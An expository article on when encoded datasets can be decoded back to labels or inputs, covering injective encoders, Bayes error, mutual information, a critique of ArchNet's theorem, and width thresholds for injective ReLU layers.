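# Recovering labels or inputs from an invertibly encoded dataset with a neural network

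## What an encoded dataset is and what it means to decode it

An encoded dataset is a collection of data in which a function, often a neural network, has replaced every item with a list of numbers computed from it. Decoding means recovering the item, or some fact about it such as its category, from that list. The problem comes up when a company stores its documents in encoded form and a thief copies the database, or when someone wants to train a classifier on an outside machine without letting the machine's owner see the training pictures. If the function never gives two different items the same list, no information is lost and a decoder exists, though finding or running it may not be feasible.

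### Datasets, encoders and decoders

A labelled dataset is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses photographs of cats and dogs as an example. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the label is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Supervised learning fits a function from inputs to labels, using such pairs as examples.

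An encoder is a function f that turns each input x into an encoding z = f(x). In machine learning the encoder is usually a neural network, and people call its output an embedding. The encoders in *DuoJEPA* (2026), a paper on translating between the outputs of different encoders, turn each image or text into 768 numbers. A cipher that scrambles a file with a secret key is also an encoder, even though it isn't a network. Encoding a labelled dataset replaces each pair (x, y) with (f(x), y) and leaves the labels unchanged.

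*ArchNet* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a scheme for hiding training data from the machines that train on it, defines two kinds of decoder. For an encoder f, a decoder to inputs is a function g with g(f(x)) = x for every input x in the dataset, and a decoder to labels is a function h with h(f(x)) = y, where y is the label of x. Suppose an encoder replaces every photograph of a dog with 0 and every photograph of a cat with 1. Its label decoder is trivial, but it has no decoder to inputs, because thousands of different dog photographs all become 0. Getting labels from inputs is easier, since anyone who can restore a photograph can see which animal it shows.

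### Injective, surjective, bijective

A function f from a set X to a set Z is injective, or lossless, if different inputs always give different outputs (x ≠ x′ implies f(x) ≠ f(x′)). It is surjective if every element of Z is the output of some input, and bijective if it is both injective and surjective.

Injectivity depends on which inputs are allowed. Squaring is not injective on the real numbers, since 3 and −3 both square to 9, but it is injective on the non-negative numbers. An encoder can map two possible images to the same output and still give each image in a particular dataset its own output, so a claim that an encoder is lossless is incomplete without the set of inputs it applies to.

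A decoder that recovers inputs is a left inverse of f, meaning a function g with g(f(x)) = x for all x in X. A function has a left inverse if and only if it is injective, because g can recover every input only if no two inputs share an encoding.

Many encoders map into a larger space than the one they start from, so they can be injective without being bijective. For example, the function that sends a number t to the point (t, 0) in the plane is injective, and its left inverse drops the second coordinate. It is not surjective, since no t maps to (0, 1). Bijections between the line and the plane exist, but none is continuous, and the usual network layers are continuous functions. A continuous injective encoder from d real numbers to more than d real numbers therefore always misses part of its target space. It is still invertible on its image, the set of points it reaches.

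A left inverse of the encoder may return anything for a point outside the encoder's image, meaning a point the encoder could never produce. This matters when a small storage error moves an encoding to such a point.

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) presents two image classifiers, one injective but not bijective and the other bijective. The first pads its input with zeros, doubling the roughly 150,000 numbers in a picture before the main layers, and has only a left inverse. The second keeps the count constant from the picture to the last layer before classification.

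### A running example with four points

The smallest dataset that shows most of what can happen has four inputs, the pairs (x1, x2) where each coordinate is 0 or 1. The label is x1 XOR x2 ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one coordinate is 1. The encoder appends the product x1x2, so (x1, x2) becomes (x1, x2, x1x2).

| Input (x1, x2) | Label | Encoding (x1, x2, x1x2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
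| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |

This encoder is injective because it keeps x1 and x2 unchanged, so different inputs have different encodings. This also holds when x1 and x2 are arbitrary real numbers. A left inverse sends (a, b, c) to (a, b). The encoder is not surjective onto the eight corners of the cube, since it reaches only four of them and misses (0, 0, 1), for example. The third coordinate adds no information to the first two, but it changes how simple a label decoder can be.

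### Networks, training and accuracy

A neural network is a chain of layers. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the standard layer as taking a vector z, computing Wz + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the biases, and then applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The first step alone is a linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so adding depth would be pointless.

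No single weighted sum of x1 and x2 with a threshold gives the XOR label for all four points above. Two ReLU units give it exactly, because ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs in the order of the table.

Training sets the decoder's weights, starting from arbitrary values. A loss function J measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small step size. If the network recovers labels, the right answers are the labels. If it recovers inputs, they are the original inputs, and the loss is typically the squared distance between the restored input and the original. The procedure settles in a local minimum, which may not be a good one.

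By a well-known theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This can mislead because, as Hanada points out, the theorem shows only that good weights exist. It doesn't give the number of units needed, which may be enormous, or guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights.

People hold back part of the dataset to check whether training has worked. Test accuracy is the fraction of these unseen examples that the network labels correctly. A network that does well on them generalises, while one that does well only on its training examples has overfitted, in the extreme case by memorising them. Accuracy means little unless we know what guessing would score. In Hanada's example of a cancer test, 99% of the samples are healthy, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate.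 If training uses all four XOR points, test accuracy has no meaning because no unseen input is left.

### Four questions to ask of an encoding

Given an encoder and a dataset, one can ask whether a decoder exists, whether it tolerates noise, whether it can be learned from a finite number of examples, and whether it can run in feasible time. People often assume that if a decoder exists, it also meets the other three conditions.

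A decoder that recovers the inputs exists exactly when the encoder is injective, meaning that it maps different inputs to different encodings. Recovering the labels requires only that inputs with different labels have different encodings. For example, if an encoder keeps only "dog" or "cat" from each input, a decoder can recover the label but generally not the input.

An encoding may contain noise because computers store numbers with limited precision or because someone disturbs it on purpose. The effect depends on how much the recovered input moves when the encoding moves slightly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse g, the smallest L for which the distance between g(z) and g(z′) is at most L times the distance between z and z′, for all encodings z and z′. In the XOR example L is 1, since dropping a coordinate never pushes two points further apart. An encoder that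 sends (x1, x2) to (x1, x2/1,000,000) is still injective, but L is a million, and an error of one millionth in the second coordinate is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Rounding the encoding to three decimal places destroys x2. Trained networks can have the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the inverse of their i-RevNet was very sensitive to small changes in many directions, although ordinary round-off did not affect it much.

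Learning a decoder from examples can fail even when a fast decoder exists. Suppose an encoder gives each of a million inputs its own codeword, picked at random from a long list. Anyone with the full table can decode a codeword instantly, but someone who has seen only a thousand inputs with their codewords can decode only those, because the assignments follow no pattern.

Real encoders are rarely that bad, but Chang and colleagues report a case that comes close. They trained a small convolutional network, a type suited to images, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It reached 97.31% accuracy on the original images, 97.26% on images encoded with ArchNet, and 12.65% on images encrypted with RC4, an older cipher. Guessing would give about 10%. Anyone with the key can undo RC4 exactly. The experiment doesn't show whether far more encrypted images would have helped, or whether no network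 of reasonable size could have classified them.

The last possibility concerns computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with intercepted enemy messages. An interceptor with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in classical information theory they still contain the enemy's plans, but an interceptor with an ordinary computer learns next to nothing. The paper's other example is RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, so anyone can produce as many examples as they like by encrypting their own messages. For keys of the usual length, no publicly known method recovers the message from the encrypted text in feasible time without the private key. Trying every message would work in principle, but for messages of only 100 binary digits it would take some 40 billion years at a trillion tries a second.

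### What the decoder's builder holds

The answers also depend on who is trying to decode the dataset. The owner of the encoder faces a different problem from a thief who stole the encoded file, even if their encodings are identical.

Someone who has the encoder's weights can decode without training anything, using a method described in *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to reconstruct private data from trained models. The method starts from a guess x̂, computes f(x̂), measures its distance to the target encoding, and follows the gradient back through the encoder to improve the guess. For images, the loss usually includes a penalty that favours natural-looking pictures, since many unnatural ones can produce nearly the same output. The drawback is that each encoding needs a separate search.

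When paired examples are available, meaning inputs together with their encodings, a more direct approach is to train a decoder on them. The trained decoder then reconstructs each input in a single forward pass. Anyone with the encoder's weights can generate pairs at will, and so can anyone who can send inputs to the encoder and read the results. Some methods also query the encoder during decoding. According to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), the earlier text-recovery method vec2text needs several queries for each text it restores.

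Labelled encodings are pairs (f(x), y) without the x. In ArchNet, the remote machine receives only these pairs, while the data's owner keeps the encoder and the decoder that recovers inputs. The machine can train a decoder to labels in the ordinary way, but not a decoder to inputs, because it has no inputs to compare the outputs with. Chang and colleagues conclude from this that the original data are hard to steal, which follows only if the machine's owner has no other knowledge of the data.

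Someone who has only the encodings must rely entirely on that outside knowledge to decode them. In the XOR example, the encoder that sends (x1, x2) to (x2, x1, x1x2) produces the same four points, so the points alone don't determine whether (1, 0, 0) stands for the input (1, 0) or for (0, 1). The same ambiguity exists for any encoder, because permuting the inputs before encoding them gives the same set of encodings. Choosing between the possible decodings requires some idea of what the data are and how encoders of that kind behave.

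*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate vectors from an unknown text encoder's space into a known one's without any matching pairs. The researchers assumed only that the hidden documents were English text and that they had a different text encoder to experiment with. The method depends on a conjecture that text encoders with the same training objective arrange texts in much the same shape, even when their architectures and training data differ. The translated vectors were close enough to the true ones for the researchers to infer sensitive facts about the documents, such as the topic of an email.

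## Why a lossless encoding leaves the labels recoverable in principle

If an encoder is injective on a dataset and some classifier labels the original inputs correctly, then some classifier also labels the encodings correctly. The proof is short, but it shows only that the second classifier exists.

### Decode, then classify

Let f be the encoder, S the set of inputs, and c a classifier, which assigns a label c(x) to every x in S. Because f is injective on S, it has a left inverse g, with g(f(x)) = x for every x in S. Define a label decoder by h(z) = c(g(z)), which recovers the input from the encoding z and then classifies it. For any x in S,

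h(f(x)) = c(g(f(x))) = c(x).

So h gives every encoding the label that c gives the original. It is wrong on an encoding exactly when c is wrong on the original, so the two have the same accuracy.

In the XOR example, g drops the third coordinate and c is the formula with two ReLU units, so h(z1, z2, z3) = ReLU(z1 + z2) − 2·ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1). This recipe doesn't always produce the simplest decoder, since z1 + z2 − 2z3 gives the same four labels without any ReLU units.

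If g and c are both neural networks, h is one as well. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this as a basic property of networks. The last linear step of g and the first linear step of c merge into one, so h has the hidden layers of g followed by those of c.

Conversely, any classifier h on the encodings gives a classifier h(f(x)) on the inputs with the same accuracy, even if f is not injective. An encoding therefore cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, although it can make a good classifier easier to find.

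### The Bayes error stays the same

In real data, the input often doesn't determine the label. Two people may disagree about a blurred photograph, and then no classifier can be right every time. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang et al., 2021) defines the Bayes classifier as the rule that gives each input its most probable label. The Bayes error is the probability that this label is wrong, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Flipping each XOR label with probability 10% gives a Bayes error of 10%.

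An injective encoder f does not change the Bayes error. Decoding with g and then applying the best classifier on inputs gives a classifier on encodings with the same error rate, so the Bayes error of the encodings is no higher than that of the inputs. Encoding with f and then applying the best classifier on encodings gives a classifier on inputs with the same error rate, so the Bayes error of the encodings is also no lower.

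Theisen and colleagues prove the equality differently, for invertible maps between spaces of the same dimension. They write the Bayes error as an integral containing ratios of the classes' probability densities. At each point, the map multiplies all the densities by the same factor, which depends on how much it stretches or shrinks volume there. This factor cancels within the ratios, and where it remains outside them, it cancels with the change in the volume element. The proof doesn't extend to an encoder into a larger space, where the encodings usually occupy a set of zero volume and so have no density. The composition argument covers that case because it doesn't use densities.

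The researchers needed the result because nobody knows the exact distribution that real photographs come from, so nobody can compute their Bayes error. They instead trained an invertible network to turn normal distributions, one for each class, into something close to the distribution of the images. For two equally common normal classes with the same spread, the Bayes error is 1 − Φ(δ/2), where δ is the distance between the class centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At δ = 2 it is about 16%. Because the network is invertible, the Bayes error of the normal distributions is also the exact Bayes error of the images it generates from them. On some of these synthetic datasets, standard image classifiers came very close to the Bayes error, but the researchers warn that a model trained on a limited number of samples may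 have little chance of reaching it.

An encoder that is not injective can raise the Bayes error. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses the encoder |x| as an example. Suppose one class is spread evenly between −2 and −1 and the other between 1 and 2. The sign of x determines the class, but the encoder removes the sign, so the two classes have the same distribution after encoding. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can then do better than guessing.

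### Mutual information, in both directions

The mutual information between an input X and its label Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and a base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is one bit of uncertainty. The input removes all of it, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit.

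By the data processing inequality, no function t can increase the mutual information between the input X and the label Y, so I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). If t is an injective encoder, applying the inequality again to its inverse gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y), so the two quantities are equal.

1. The encoding is a function of the input, so I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).
2. The input is a function of the encoding, because X = g(f(X)), so I(X;Y) ≤ I(f(X);Y).

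The two quantities are therefore equal. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a more direct reason. The formula contains only the probabilities of the values, so renaming the values one-to-one does not change the result.

### Labels need less than inputs

Encoding the four XOR points by their sum, x1 + x2, maps (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to 0, 1, 1 and 2. No decoder can then tell (1, 0) from (0, 1), but both have label 1, so the rule "answer 1 if the sum is 1, otherwise 0" is always right. If the inputs are equally likely, the input has 2 bits of uncertainty and the sum has only 1.5, but the sum still contains the full bit of information about the label.

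The product x1x2 does worse. It maps three of the inputs to 0, and their labels are 0, 1 and 1. The best decoder predicts 1 when the product is 0 and is wrong about (0, 0), so the Bayes error rises from 0 to 25%. The mutual information with the label falls from 1 bit to about 0.31 bits.

Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, call a transformation universally lossless if it leaves the best achievable loss in predicting the label Y unchanged for every loss function. They prove that this holds exactly when the transformation is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the encoding is known, the input adds nothing about the label. Every injective encoder qualifies, and so does the sum. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) applies the data processing inequality in both directions to show that sufficient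 statistics preserve the mutual information, even when they have no exact inverse.

Keeping the Bayes error unchanged is easier still, and *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) notes that many functions without an inverse do so. Suppose two equally common inputs have label 1 with probability 90% and 60%, and an encoder merges them. The best guess is 1 before and after the merge, with an average error of 25%. But the encoding no longer shows which input has the more certain label, and the mutual information drops by about 0.09 bits. This loss matters to someone who needs the label probabilities for each input, but not to someone who only counts mistakes.

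Györfi and colleagues also show that when an encoder loses label information, the Bayes error rises by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the lost mutual information in natural-logarithm units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). For the product encoder, Δ is about 0.48, so the bound allows a rise of 49 percentage points, though the actual rise is 25. The bound can still be useful for small losses. If Δ is 0.0002, the Bayes error rises by at most one percentage point.

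One can also test for losslessness from samples by dividing the ranges of the input, label and encoding into small cubes and counting the examples in each. With enough data, the test eventually stops making errors. Images would require far too much data, since just halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit gives 2^784 cubes.

### What universal approximation adds

We still need to show that a neural network can approximate h. By the universal approximation theorem, as stated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, which in ordinary space is a set that is bounded and includes its own boundary. The network's nonlinear function must also not be a polynomial, and *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives this as an exact condition. With a polynomial of degree k, a network with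 one hidden layer computes only polynomials of degree k or less, however wide it is. ReLU meets the condition because it is not a polynomial.

The conditions apply to the decoder and the set of encodings, so we have to check that they still hold after encoding. If the set of inputs K is compact and f is continuous, then the set of encodings f(K) is also compact, and the left inverse g is continuous on it. To see that g is continuous, suppose a sequence of encodings converges to f(x), with x in K. Since K is compact, the corresponding inputs have at least one limit point in K, and since f is continuous, every such limit point has the encoding f(x). Because f is injective, x is the only limit point, so the inputs converge to x.

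A continuous, injective encoder can have a discontinuous inverse if its domain is not compact. For example, the encoder t → (cos t, sin t) wraps the interval [0, 2π) once around a circle. It is continuous and injective, but its inverse jumps from nearly 2π back to 0 at the point (1, 0). The interval is not compact because it lacks its right endpoint, and adding that endpoint would make the encoder send 0 and 2π to the same point.

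Labels jump from 0 to 1, but they are still continuous on the data if the classes fill disjoint compact sets, because a gap then separates the classes and the label is constant on each one. An injective continuous encoder keeps the sets compact and disjoint. Cybenko (1989) showed in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that a network with one hidden layer of units with an S-shaped activation function can separate any such sets. An output less than ½ away from the correct label rounds to it. If the classes touch, a continuous network must be wrong somewhere near the border, but the region where it is wrong can be made arbitrarily small.

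*A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) gives an upper bound of order ε^(−n) on the number of hidden units needed, where ε is the allowed error and n is the number of coordinates the network receives. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10^784. The bound covers the hardest continuous functions, and recognising digits takes far fewer units. Still, an encoder that maps into a larger space increases n, which weakens the guarantee.

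For a finite dataset, we don't need the theorem. We can choose a direction in which no two encodings have the same coordinate, project the encodings onto that line, and connect the desired outputs with straight segments. Each bend takes one ReLU unit, so a single hidden layer with fewer units than examples can reproduce every label, or every original input, exactly. The construction requires only that different inputs have different encodings. It works equally well for random labels, so it doesn't help predict examples outside the dataset.

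### ArchNet's theorem

Chang and colleagues published a version of the existence claim as the theoretical basis of ArchNet. In their Theorem 3.5, a neural network E maps a dataset S to a dataset S′ in a higher-dimensional space. They assume that S can be classified correctly and that some network D decodes what E encodes. They conclude that some network maps S′ back to S, and in the proof they also conclude that some network classifies S′.

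The theorem doesn't specify whether D recovers the inputs or only the labels. If D recovers the inputs, the theorem assumes its conclusion. If D recovers only the labels, the theorem is false. For example, the encoder that sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, 0, 0) takes the XOR points from two dimensions to three. A network can compute the label from the sum, but no network can recover the inputs.

The proof itself doesn't use D. It relies on what Chang and colleagues call function compound closure, a set of functions that contains the composition of any two of its members and the inverse of that composition, if there is one. They then declare that the usual network layers form such a set. This either adds the inverses to the set by definition or includes only those that already exist, so it doesn't show that a particular encoder has one. Several of the layers they list have no inverse. Max pooling,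 which keeps the largest of a group of numbers, turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 1, and they advise against pooling in the encoder because it loses information. A single ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, although a whole layer of ReLUs can be injective under conditions that the next section covers.

The remaining step of the proof is that, since a fully connected layer can reduce the number of coordinates, some network can bring S′ back to the original space and restore S. But a network can output the right number of coordinates without recovering the right values. For example, an encoder with all its weights at zero turns every image into the same list of 15,680 numbers. A fully connected layer can shrink that list to 784 numbers, but they will be the same for every digit. The proof applies unchanged to this encoder, so it can't be correct as written. A constant encoder is an extreme case,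 though, since a linear layer into a larger space with randomly drawn weights is injective with probability 1.

The last step, from restoring S to classifying S′, is sound because it is the composition from the start of this section. The theorem is also easy to repair by replacing the assumption about D with the assumption that E is injective on S. The straight-line construction above then gives both decoders. The repaired theorem implies that a network that undoes the encoding exists, which is bad for secrecy, but it does not establish whether training will find the decoders.

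### ArchNet's design and results

In practice, Chang and colleagues obtain ArchNet's decoder by training one network to reproduce its input through a wide middle layer, then cutting it in two. The front half becomes the encoder, and the back half becomes the decoder that recovers the inputs. For MNIST, the encoder consists of convolutions and one fully connected layer that maps 7,840 numbers to 15,680, followed by a ReLU. The fully connected layer accounts for nearly all of this version's 123 million weights. The version for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, has about 15,000 weights, and its encoder has no fully connected layer or ReLU.

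The success of this training is better evidence that the encoding is lossless than the theorem is. If the distance from each restored image to its original is less than half the distance between the two most similar images in the dataset, no two images can share an encoding. Chang and colleagues report a reconstruction accuracy above 99%, but they don't explain how they score a restored image, so it is hard to tell whether this condition holds.

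They also compared originals, ArchNet encodings and RC4-encrypted images on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, and on CIFAR-10, for which they used a much deeper classifier. Both datasets have ten classes, as MNIST does, so guessing would again be right about 10% of the time.

| Dataset | Originals | ArchNet encodings | RC4-encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.31% | 97.26% | 12.65% |
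| Fashion-MNIST | 82.31% | 84.15% | 10.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.22% | 79.80% | 10.65% |

On MNIST, the accuracy gap between the originals and the ArchNet encodings is five images out of 10,000. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier did better on the encodings than on the originals, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the move to a higher-dimensional space. No encoding can raise the best achievable accuracy, so the classifier must have been well short of that limit on the originals, and the encoding, or the luck of one training run, brought it a little closer.

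The RC4 column is harder to reconcile with the theory. RC4 combines the bits of a file with a long pseudorandom stream derived from the key, and repeating the operation with the same stream restores the file. Chang and colleagues don't report whether they used the same stream for every image. If they did, the encryption is one injective function, so the encrypted digits have the same Bayes error as the originals and the same mutual information with their labels. A decoder with 97.31% accuracy would then exist, because anyone with the key could decrypt an image and pass it to the ordinary classifier. If the stream instead continued from one image to the next, a decoder would also need to know each image's position in the file.

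Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to RC4 disrupting the distribution of the data. But they also say that ArchNet's fully connected layer breaks up the distribution so that people can't recognise the digits, and the classifier still works well on the output. Xu and colleagues describe the same gap with RSA, where plain and encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, yet predicting the label from the plain text is obviously easier. Neither mutual information nor the Bayes error can explain the difference, because both are the same for a cipher as for an encoding that a small network learns easily.

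## When a layer of ReLU units loses information

A ReLU unit maps all negative numbers to zero, but other units in the layer may preserve the information this loses. Whether the layer is injective depends on its weights and on the number of units per input dimension.

### How a layer merges inputs

A layer of m ReLU units without biases maps an input x of n numbers to ReLU(Wx). Unit i computes w_i · x, where w_i is row i of the weight matrix W. If this product is positive, the unit is active at x and its output z_i equals the product. Otherwise, z_i is 0. Each active unit gives an equation for recovering x, w_i · x = z_i, but each inactive unit gives only an inequality, w_i · x ≤ 0. Determining n unknowns takes n independent equations, so x is generally undetermined when fewer than n units are active.

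Suppose a layer with two inputs has three units, with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The layer would be injective without the ReLU, and because the rows sum to zero, at least one unit is active at every input except (0, 0). But only the first unit is active at (1, −0.2) and (1, −0.3), so both inputs give the output (1, 0, 0).

### The spanning condition

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition for a layer to be injective on all inputs. The rows with w_i · x ≥ 0 form a directed spanning set for x if every list of n numbers is a weighted sum of them. The layer is injective if and only if it has a directed spanning set for every x.

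The condition is necessary because, if the collected rows don't span the space at some x, some direction v is at right angles to all of them. Moving from x along v then leaves their products unchanged. The products of the other rows are strictly negative at x, so they stay negative after a small enough move, and ReLU still outputs zero for them. The layer therefore gives two different inputs the same output.

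*The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) gives a short proof of the other direction. Suppose a and b have the same output, and let z be their midpoint. Take any row with w_i · z ≥ 0. If its unit has a positive output, then w_i · a = w_i · b. If its output is 0, neither w_i · a nor w_i · b is positive, and since their average is at least 0, both must be 0. Either way, w_i is perpendicular to a − b. The rows with w_i · z ≥ 0 span the space, so a = b.

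Both arguments still work with biases if we collect the rows with w_i · x + b_i ≥ 0 instead. Adding biases to a layer that merges inputs can't make it injective, because far from the origin they are too small to switch the inactive units on. But they can make an injective layer merge inputs. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together determine the number x, but ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) are both 0 for every x between −1 and 1.

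Puthawala and colleagues also claim that a layer with biases is injective if and only if the layer obtained by dropping the units with negative biases and setting the other biases to 0 is injective. If the reduced layer is injective, so is the original, but the converse is false. For example, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) together determine x, since their difference is x + 1. The reduction drops the second unit and leaves ReLU(x), which is not injective. Applying the same two units to each coordinate gives a counterexample for any input dimension.

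### Why at least 2n units

An injective ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n units. Some input x is not orthogonal to any nonzero row of the weight matrix. The rows whose dot product with x is positive must span the input space, so there are at least n of them. At −x the signs flip, so the rows whose dot product with x is negative must also span the space, which takes at least n more.

A layer of 2n units is enough if W stacks the identity matrix I on its negative, W = [I; −I]. The layer then outputs ReLU(x) followed by ReLU(−x), so each coordinate has one unit for its positive values and another for its negative values. Subtracting the second half of the output from the first recovers the input, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For example, (3, −2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 2), and (3, 0) − (0, 2) = (3, −2).

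Puthawala and colleagues prove that every injective layer with 2n units has essentially this form, with rows consisting of n independent vectors and a negative multiple of each. Any further rows can be added to such a layer, since extra units never destroy information. They also built an image generator with such paired filters and trained it on photographs of faces. Its pictures scored about as well as those of an ordinary generator, and recovering the code behind a picture worked better.

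The fully connected ReLU layer in ArchNet's MNIST encoder has this ratio of units to inputs. It would be injective on every possible input only if its rows came in exactly opposite pairs, and ordinary training doesn't push the weights toward such pairs. If the encoder is lossless on digits, it is because digits fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

### Random weights and the worst input

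Mathematicians usually study unstructured layers by drawing each weight independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, much as programmers do before training. At any fixed x, each unit is then active with probability ½. A layer with 2.1n units has about 1.05n active ones, and earlier work showed that this is enough to recover an x chosen before the weights are drawn. For an image of 784 pixels, the layer would have 1,646 units, about 823 of them active. Fewer than 784 are active only about 3% of the time, and this probability shrinks as n grows.

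Injectivity is more demanding because it must hold for every x, including one chosen after seeing the weights. Any n Gaussian rows are linearly independent with probability 1, so the active rows span the input space exactly when there are at least n of them. Xie proves that the layer is injective exactly when every nonzero x has at least n active units.

Puthawala and colleagues tested the width 2.1n with MNIST digits as inputs and found a bad x, called x₀, by averaging the directions of all the rows and reversing the sign. On average, x₀ points away from the rows. In m times the product w_i · x₀, row i itself contributes about −√n, and the other rows add random noise with a standard deviation of about √m. Unit i is active only if the noise exceeds √n, which has probability Φ(−√(n/m)), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At m = 2.1n this is about 24.5%,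 so only about 0.51n units are active, about half the number needed. By the same formula, x₀ activates too few units at every width up to about 3.4n.

The researchers then mixed x₀ with two digits in varying proportions. Each mixture that activated too few units shared its output with infinitely many other inputs. They also added noise to the outputs of three mixtures and tried to restore the inputs, keeping the best of ten attempts. The restored images were worse where too few units were active. At one of the unmixed digits, however, the layer had a directed spanning set, so that digit could in principle be recovered from its output. The experiment shows that the layer is not injective on all inputs, but because x₀ is not a digit, it doesn't show that the layer gives two real digits the same output.

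### The width threshold for Gaussian weights

In the following results, n grows while the ratio m/n stays fixed. "Injective" means that the probability of injectivity approaches 1, and "not injective" means that it approaches 0.

Cover's theorem of 1965 gives a simple lower bound on the m needed for injectivity. For slightly fewer than 2n random rows, there is almost certainly an x at which none of the units is active. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, apply this to the first 2n rows of a layer. When m is below 3n, fewer than n units remain, so the layer is not injective even if all of them are active at that x. Xie improves the bound to 4n by noticing that x depends only on the first rows, so the remaining rows are independent of it and only about half of their units are active.

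Upper bounds are harder to prove because the proof must rule out every bad x at once. Puthawala and colleagues proved an upper bound of 10.5 by adding the probabilities of the possible failures, which overcounts. Paleka and Clum lowered the bound to 9.091, and a heuristic from geometry suggested that the true threshold was about 8.34. Maillard and colleagues refuted this by proving that any ratio above about 7.65 is enough.

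They also predicted the threshold itself with methods from statistical physics. If H(u) is the number of units active in direction u, the quantity of interest is the smallest value of H over all directions. Physicists would call H an energy and look for its lowest state. They replace the minimum with a smoother quantity,

−(1/(βn)) log ∫ exp(−β H(u)) du,

where the integral averages over all directions. As β grows, the directions with the fewest active units dominate the average, and the quantity approaches the minimum of H divided by n. The layer changes from not injective to injective where this minimum crosses 1. The calculation gave a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982, but it relied on the replica method, which was not rigorous for this problem.

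Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, came close to the same figure by a different method, a sequence of increasingly refined estimates. The second was 6.7157 and the third 6.7004. Xie notes that both depend on assumptions that Stojnic's equations don't establish.

In October 2026 Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula from physics gives it. One difficulty was that the worst directions might occupy too little of the sphere to affect the average. Xie showed that directions close to the worst always occupy at least a fraction e^(−Cn) of the sphere, for some constant C, which is enough to affect the average. Exact arithmetic shows that the threshold is below 7. The value near 6.698 comes from ordinary numerical computation, in which successively finer versions of the formula gave 6.7157, 6.7004 and eventually 6.6981.

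| Ratio m/n | Result for Gaussian weights | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3.3 | not injective | Puthawala and colleagues | proved |
| below 4 | not injective | Xie | proved |
| 6.6979 to 6.6982 | location of the threshold | Maillard and colleagues | formula proved by Xie, decimals numerical |
| 6.7004 | estimate of the threshold | Stojnic | depends on assumptions |
| 7 and above | injective | Xie | proved |
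| above 7.65 | injective | Maillard and colleagues | proved |
| 10.5 and above | injective | Puthawala and colleagues | proved |

If the limit is approximately accurate at n = 784, a Gaussian layer needs about 5,250 units, while a layer of opposite pairs needs only 1,568. Neither figure describes a trained layer, whose weights are no longer independent random draws.

### Deep stacks

If every layer of a network is injective, so is the network. If the first layer merges two inputs, no later layer can separate them. But the network can still be injective if a later layer merges two points, as long as the earlier layers never produce both. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of a second layer with identity weights. This layer is not injective on all inputs, but it leaves the first layer's outputs unchanged because they are never negative.

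Applying the single-layer threshold to each layer in turn wastes units. Four Gaussian layers would end with about 2,000 (6.7⁴) times as many units as input dimensions. Fewer are enough because the first layer's outputs form an n-dimensional set made of flat pieces, however many units the layer has. Points on two different pieces differ by a vector from a space of at most 2n dimensions, so a second Gaussian layer loses nothing if each input activates at least 2n of its units.

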